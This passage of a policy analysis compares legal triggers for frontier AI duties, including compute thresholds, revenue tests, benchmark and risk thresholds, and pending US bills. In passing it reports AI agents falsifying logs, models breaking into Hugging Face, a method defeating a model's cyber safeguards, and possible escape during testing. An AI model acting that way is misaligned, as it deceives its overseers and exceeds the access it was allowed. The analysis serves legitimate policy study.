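### What outside checks can verify

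Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. According to METR's summary of the laws, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and charge a fee that does not depend on its findings. The developer must provide the material the audit reasonably requires, but may insist that auditors read sensitive documents on its premises. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied and explain any material deviation.

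An auditor in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would have had to choose between the two readings of the framework, which would at least have produced an independent opinion, though perhaps months after the model's release. If the auditor had accepted OpenAI's reading, they would then have checked that the company had run its autonomy proxies and consulted its experts. The law wouldn't have required the auditor to decide whether the proxies were any good.

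A company can also make an audit easier to pass by promising less. Gallagher criticizes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework for this, arguing that it is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

Outside testers can examine the model and its safeguards directly. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK's AISI spent about ten hours testing the model's cyber safeguards. It found a single method that defeated them on 78% of the test requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. An audit of the company's procedures could miss a weakness like this. But a test covers only one version of a model and its safeguards, and it can't show whether the company followed its rules when it decided to release the model.

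Reporting standards such as STREAM help readers judge whether a company has disclosed enough to make sense of a result. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that the model passed 80% of the simulated network attacks, and explains that one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. A model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts would still have a 56% chance of passing such a scenario. Without the number of attempts, a reader might wrongly conclude that the model succeeded in 80% of its attempts. A reporting standard can expose such an omission, but it can't show whether the company reported its results honestly or chose a relevant test.

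Investigators can find out what happened in an incident if the company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research discovered the falsified logs, but OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had already detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked or how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved in that period, but very limited evidence of how the company behaved.

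## Which results should create legal duties

A legal trigger is the fact that brings a duty into force, and it determines which models a law covers. Audits and investigations can show whether a company followed its own rules, but not whether the law covered the right models. SB 53's triggers are training compute and revenue. Legislators could instead use a test score, a capability threshold, an estimate of risk or an incident. Each would cover different models and give companies different reasons to look for danger or to avoid finding it.

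| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Very large models, before anyone tests them | Efficiently trained models; ability gained by running a model for longer | Training just below the line |
| **Company revenue** | Companies that can afford the work | Well-funded laboratories that sell little | Delaying sales, or giving models away |
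| **Benchmark score** | Capable models of any size | Dangers outside the benchmark | Weak elicitation; choosing a convenient test |
| **Developer's capability threshold** | Dangers the developer has thought about | Dangers it has overlooked or would rather not find | Vague thresholds |
| **Government's capability threshold** | The same dangers at every company | New dangers, until officials revise it | Tuning models to stay below an official cut-off |
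| **Estimate of risk** | Attackers and safeguards as well as ability | Events nobody has imagined | Low guesses for whatever nobody can test |
| **Incident** | Dangers that have already appeared | The first catastrophe | Poor monitoring |

A company learns its compute and revenue figures early, but they are weak evidence of danger. An incident is much stronger evidence, but it may come too late. These triggers therefore suit different duties. A law can reasonably require a company to test a model because it is large, but it would be strange to ban the model for that reason alone.

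### Counting computing power

A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will need before it begins, because it has to reserve the chips. Suppose it uses 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the run achieves 40% of that speed. The total is

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26,

which is just over SB 53's line. An inspector could check this against the company's chip logs and cloud invoices without knowing any virology, and the company can't lower the total by writing bad prompts. A compute line can also catch a model whose dangers nobody has thought to test for.

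The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters already recognised that models trained with the same amount of computing can pose different levels of danger.

A statement Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 makes the 10^26-operation line much harder to defend. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He said better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs, and that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. The total is therefore easy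 to check only with access to the company's records.

If Anthropic counted operations as SB 53 does, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, those models are not frontier models under the act. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks from frontier models, so under the act, a model below the threshold cannot pose a catastrophic risk, whatever it can help people do. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when it released such a model or cover it in its framework. Some of the system cards it published this year may have been voluntary.

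SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the compute threshold, and Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, not all. If so, Anthropic's employees would keep their whistleblower protection for models of any size. But a new company that matched Anthropic's models but trained each of its own with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under SB 53, or under the New York and Illinois laws, which use the same threshold.

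This gap will probably widen. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in late 2027, just above the EU's threshold. Training compute also excludes the computing used to run a model, and the UK's AISI found that hacking agents keep making progress when they can run for longer.

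Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and he rejected any solution not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

California's Department of Technology, whose recommendations on the definition are due by 1 January 2027, could propose a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. That would match the EU's and probably cover many of the models the current threshold misses. But it would also cover older models that are weak by today's standards, and better algorithms would soon let capable models fall below the new threshold too. If the threshold only has to identify companies worth watching, as its defenders could argue, one large model per company is enough.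 That holds for today's leading companies but is less likely to hold for their future competitors.

### Revenue and spending

A revenue threshold limits the burden on small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company's models can do. A laboratory funded by investors can train a powerful model before it has any customers, and a company that gives its models away may never earn much from them.

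The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds spending to the test. In the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, a "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argued that this approach lets smaller innovators build new technologies instead of dealing with red tape.

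Spending can identify companies that training compute misses, because a company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations still pays for researchers, failed experiments and chips. But the bill requires developers to meet both a spending test and a revenue test. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion and spent it all on AI would not count as "large" if it had sold only $40 million worth of services. The bill also keeps the 10^26 threshold, so the spending test can only narrow the group of covered companies, not add those whose models fall below the threshold.

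The July text also lets officials raise the compute line but not lower it. When they review the line, they must take account of improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. If Kaplan's description is right, they would have to record every two years that the line was missing dangerous models and then leave it unchanged.

### Tests that bring a model in or let it out

SB 1047's drafters saw that compute could become a poor measure. Their first version, in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The benchmark clause might have covered the Claude models that SB 53 now does not cover.

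Critics pointed out that the clause could also cover small developers. As training became cheaper, more companies would train models that matched a large model from 2024, even if that level of ability no longer seemed dangerous. They might not know they were covered until they had finished training and run the benchmarks. In June 2024, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the clause with a requirement that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. This gave small companies certainty, but it excluded any model that cost less, however capable it was.

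The early bill also used tests to exempt models from most of its safety duties. A developer could claim an exemption if it could reasonably rule out that a model had a hazardous capability, or would come close to having one, after allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. It could do this before training by showing that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked such capabilities or was already exempt. Otherwise, it could test the finished model.

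This approach had the advantage that a company couldn't avoid the duties by not testing, because they applied unless the developer produced evidence of safety. But the developer had to certify its claim under penalty of perjury, and critics argued that nobody could honestly rule out every hazardous capability in a model that didn't exist yet. One could also object that the rule was too lenient, because companies exempted themselves. An early mistake could lead to others, since each exempt model could serve as the comparison for the next.

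After the change in June, the exemption also mattered less, because the cost requirement already excluded most of the small developers it would have helped. The final bill dropped the exemption and required developers to assess every covered model. This was simpler, but it removed a reward for careful testing, because developers with excellent evidence that a model was safe had the same basic duties as those with none.

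The EU uses both a compute threshold and official judgement. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the European Commission. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold, but the duties continue if the Commission rejects the argument.

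The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, its training data and how many people use it. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A company whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

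The power to designate would let the Commission cover an efficient model without lowering the compute threshold for everyone. Companies would face some uncertainty, since they can't tell from a single number whether they will be covered. The Commission also has to notice the model and gather enough evidence to justify its decision, and people may already be using it by then. Even so, designation is a better answer to Anthropic's statement than a lower fixed threshold, because it still works if compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability.

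### The incentive not to look

If a dangerous test result creates expensive duties, a company has a reason to avoid getting one. Without lying, it can skip the test or run it with too few attempts or too little computing time.

A company whose test results are all honest can still choose which ones to submit. Suppose a law covers models that score at least 50% on a 100-question test, and a model would answer 52% of such questions correctly on average. It would score below 50% by chance about 31% of the time. If the company can run three versions of the test and submit the lowest score, the model's chance of falling outside the law rises to 1 − 0.69³, or about 67%.

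Legislators can reduce this problem by basing the duty to test on a measure such as compute or spending, rather than on a test result. They can also require developers to name the test, the number of attempts and the cut-off before training ends, and require someone else to run it. A missing or weak test could then count against the developer, as it did under SB 1047's exemption. A company would still be tempted to keep testing until it got a reassuring answer, but it would produce results that an outsider could examine.

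Letting the government set the threshold would prevent a company from interpreting its own wording, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that tech companies cannot be trusted to set safety rules for their own products. An official threshold would also let regulators compare companies. But officials would need to know as much about each danger as the developers do, and a published threshold would show every company how capable its models could be without triggering extra duties.

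They would also need tests that still work. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned that rules based on AI capabilities depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill this role. A post titled *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests measuring models on unsolved problems instead. That would be hard to use in law, because unsolved problems have no human baseline, and solving one in mathematics reveals little about whether a model can help someone release a chemical weapon.

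Duties triggered by incidents can also reward ignorance, because a company that doesn't monitor its models will have fewer incidents to report. SB 53 adds to the problem by requiring an injury for two of the four types of incident it covers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act drops that requirement. Any loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights would count, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", which could also describe many trivial failures. This seems acceptable for a duty to report, since officials can ignore reports of trivial failures but can't investigate incidents they never hear about.

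An incident is a riskier basis for a shutdown. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). An incident gives officials concrete evidence and political support for acting. But if officials had to wait for an incident before using this power, they could not use it to prevent a catastrophe that was itself the first incident.

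### Capability or risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state how much harm, at what probability, is too much. They find risk thresholds harder to evaluate reliably but more principled, because people care about capabilities only for the harm they might cause. They therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to work out a capability threshold, and base their decisions mainly on the capability threshold.

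The invented four-stage attack used earlier shows how this would work. People attempt it twice a year, 1% of attempts succeed without the model, and one success in ten hurts more than 50 people. Suppose a regulator will accept at most 0.001 additional attacks of that size a year. The model may then raise an attempt's chance of success by

0.001 / (2 × 0.1) = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

If the model helps only with the third stage, the total reaches 1.5% when the model raises that stage's success rate from 40% to 60%. The capability threshold is therefore a 60% success rate in a trial of that stage.

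Suppose suppliers start checking their customers more carefully, and the chance of getting through the second stage falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The same limit on risk would then allow a success rate of 80% at the third stage. A company that kept the old threshold would restrict a model that was now acceptable. If the checks became weaker instead, it would release a model that was too dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues criticize current capability thresholds because they often neglect the threat landscape and other conditions outside the model.

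Some researchers have proposed more explicit links between capability thresholds and quantitative tiers of risk. Others doubt that this method works for every harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that measures of model performance may not capture risks to fundamental rights at all, and they cite work arguing that such harms are hard to express in terms of risk management. This objection matters more in the EU, whose law covers those rights, than in California, whose definition already uses casualties and dollars.

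The main legal objection to risk thresholds is that when forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 200, a company can find a respectable expert whose estimate puts its model below almost any limit. A court would find it easier to decide whether 60% of participants completed a task, though someone would still have to justify setting the threshold at 60%.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds, because the public bears much of the risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI law could use a similar pair of limits, restricting models above the upper limit and requiring developers to reduce risks that fall between the two, so that less would depend on one exact estimate.

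### Marginal and absolute risk

Legislators must also decide whether to regulate a model's absolute risk, which is the total danger it poses, or only its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to that of existing models. Companies have a good argument for marginal risk, because restricting one of several interchangeable models protects nobody and mostly punishes the last company to finish, which might be a smaller one with better safeguards.

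European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This works because existing transport systems are normally quite safe. In AI, the state of the art may itself be getting more dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines could hide a gradual rise in total risk.

If five developers each release five models in a year, and each release raises the total risk by 10%, the risk ends the year at almost 11 times its starting level (1.1^25). A rule that allowed increases of up to 10% would have allowed every release. Such a rule also rewards developers for waiting, because once a rival has released a dangerous model without proper safeguards, releasing a similar model adds very little risk.

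A fixed baseline avoids this, which is the main argument for SB 53's comparison with sources other than foundation models. Other models already on the market may still matter when the government decides whether to block a particular release. Legislators could therefore use a fixed baseline to determine who must assess and reduce risk, and have the government consider marginal risk only when deciding whether to block a release. A company would then keep its duties even if rivals had similar models, but the government wouldn't block its release when doing so would not benefit the public.

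The July version of the FRONTIER Act adds a third comparison. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The comparison has some appeal, because a model that helps to cure diseases shouldn't face the same test as one that writes slightly better advertisements.

But in a cost-benefit test, the benefits could outweigh almost any risk. Suppose a model produces $100 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, or $1.3 billion at $13 million a life, which is close to the value US transport officials use. The model would pass easily. Yet few people would accept a power station with a 1% yearly chance of killing 10,000 people, however cheap its electricity. Ziosi and colleagues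 note that cost-benefit analysis is also poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty. It also ignores whether the people who benefit are the ones at risk.

### What the federal proposals choose

Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December 2026. The proposals differ mainly over who tests a model and what the government must establish before it can stop a release. The table draws on the July text of the FRONTIER Act and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares three bills. It also draws on The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) for Anthropic's draft bill, and on Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) for the government's existing practice.

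| Proposal or practice | Who tests the model | When the government can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal review begun in June 2026** | The government, with up to 30 days' access before release | Officials have used export controls and informal requests |
| **Anthropic's leaked draft** | Evaluators who need no licence | When it shows a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Independent verifiers, which the July text requires the government to license | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk, in the July text |
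| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verifiers | When it withholds the approval that a model needs before release |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators working inside the companies | When the Commerce Secretary finds the model unacceptably dangerous |

The federal review began with an executive order that called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

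The best argument for this approach is speed, because officials don't have to wait for Congress. They can also act on classified information about an attacker or a weapon that no legislator could have written into a statute. But a developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether a test result, a security concern or a political dispute led to a decision. The requirements are also growing. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

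Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would have a judge decide whether the government could block a company's model. The events of June help explain why a developer would want that protection. Officials would also have to explain their evidence at a public hearing. Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A capability test can suggest that a model would help someone make a weapon, but it can't show that anyone is about to try. A judge who took the draft's word "imminent" literally might therefore never block a model on test results alone.

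The July text of the FRONTIER Act also uses the word "imminent", but it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material *risk* of harm, so on a literal reading, any such risk that exists today is "present" and therefore imminent. A court might reject that reading because it makes the word "imminent" pointless. The emergency power could be very broad or very narrow, depending on how a court reads this definition.

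The July bill assigns everyday oversight to licensed private verifiers, which assess very large developers. Each verifier must submit its proposed benchmarks and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approves prove inadequately safe, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer failed to act. This rule gives verifiers a reason to be strict that ordinary auditors lack.

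Supporters think this system can adapt faster than government rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that AI is hard to measure and changes too quickly for fixed rules. He says verifiers should therefore compete and be accountable for real outcomes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that the bill draws on specialists' expertise and leaves the Commerce Department to intervene only in an emergency.

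Critics can reply that competition might reward the verifier that developers find easiest to satisfy, and that the threat of losing a licence may come only after a model has caused harm. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate to include such standards.

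Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to satisfy a regulator and get its approval before releasing a model, so officials wouldn't have to rush to prove danger while people were already using it. The bill would also replace the current informal approvals with a system based in law. Its success would depend on the regulator's resources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar proposal, under which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

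A release gate also comes too late for some dangers. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been released. The SAFE AI Act has government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. But a model might still escape during a test unless the law also required a secure test environment.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December. It would require models to meet safety standards set by the government and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Jacobs argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that no industry gets to police itself. There are only about five frontier laboratories, which makes direct government testing more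 feasible. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that at this scale, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

Liability could also weaken the incentive to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities. If a developer has to pay for the damage whether or not it knew about the danger, it can't reduce what it owes by not testing. This works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

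Unlike the other bills, the draft would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Supporters can argue that a limit on speed gives safety work time to catch up, whereas a fixed threshold only identifies a model that already exists.

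Speed would be difficult to measure, though. A limit on computing power would miss the algorithmic improvements Kaplan describes, and a limit on test scores would require tests that stay comparable for years without becoming too easy. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would start with collecting better evidence. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, it would let federal evaluators ask companies for their own figures on how much development work AI does, including work completed without human review.

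Letting one agency set standards, test models and block them also gives it a lot of discretion. A future Commerce Secretary could use that discretion to favour one company or punish another. The sponsors promise due process, but an appeal takes time, and a developer can lose its lead during a few months' delay.

Disagreement over state laws has already changed these proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan was the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it would have overridden so many state laws. After the sponsors narrowed the override in the July bill, Bullock called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction".

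Industry has a reasonable case for one national standard, since a developer might otherwise have to satisfy 50 different definitions of the same risk. But if the national standard were weak, states would no longer have the power to correct it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined a duty of care and the power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. But talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

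None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, so developers might still have to apply SB 53's compute threshold in California even if Congress passed one of them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling to a third each year, it would fall to about a fifth over those 18 months.
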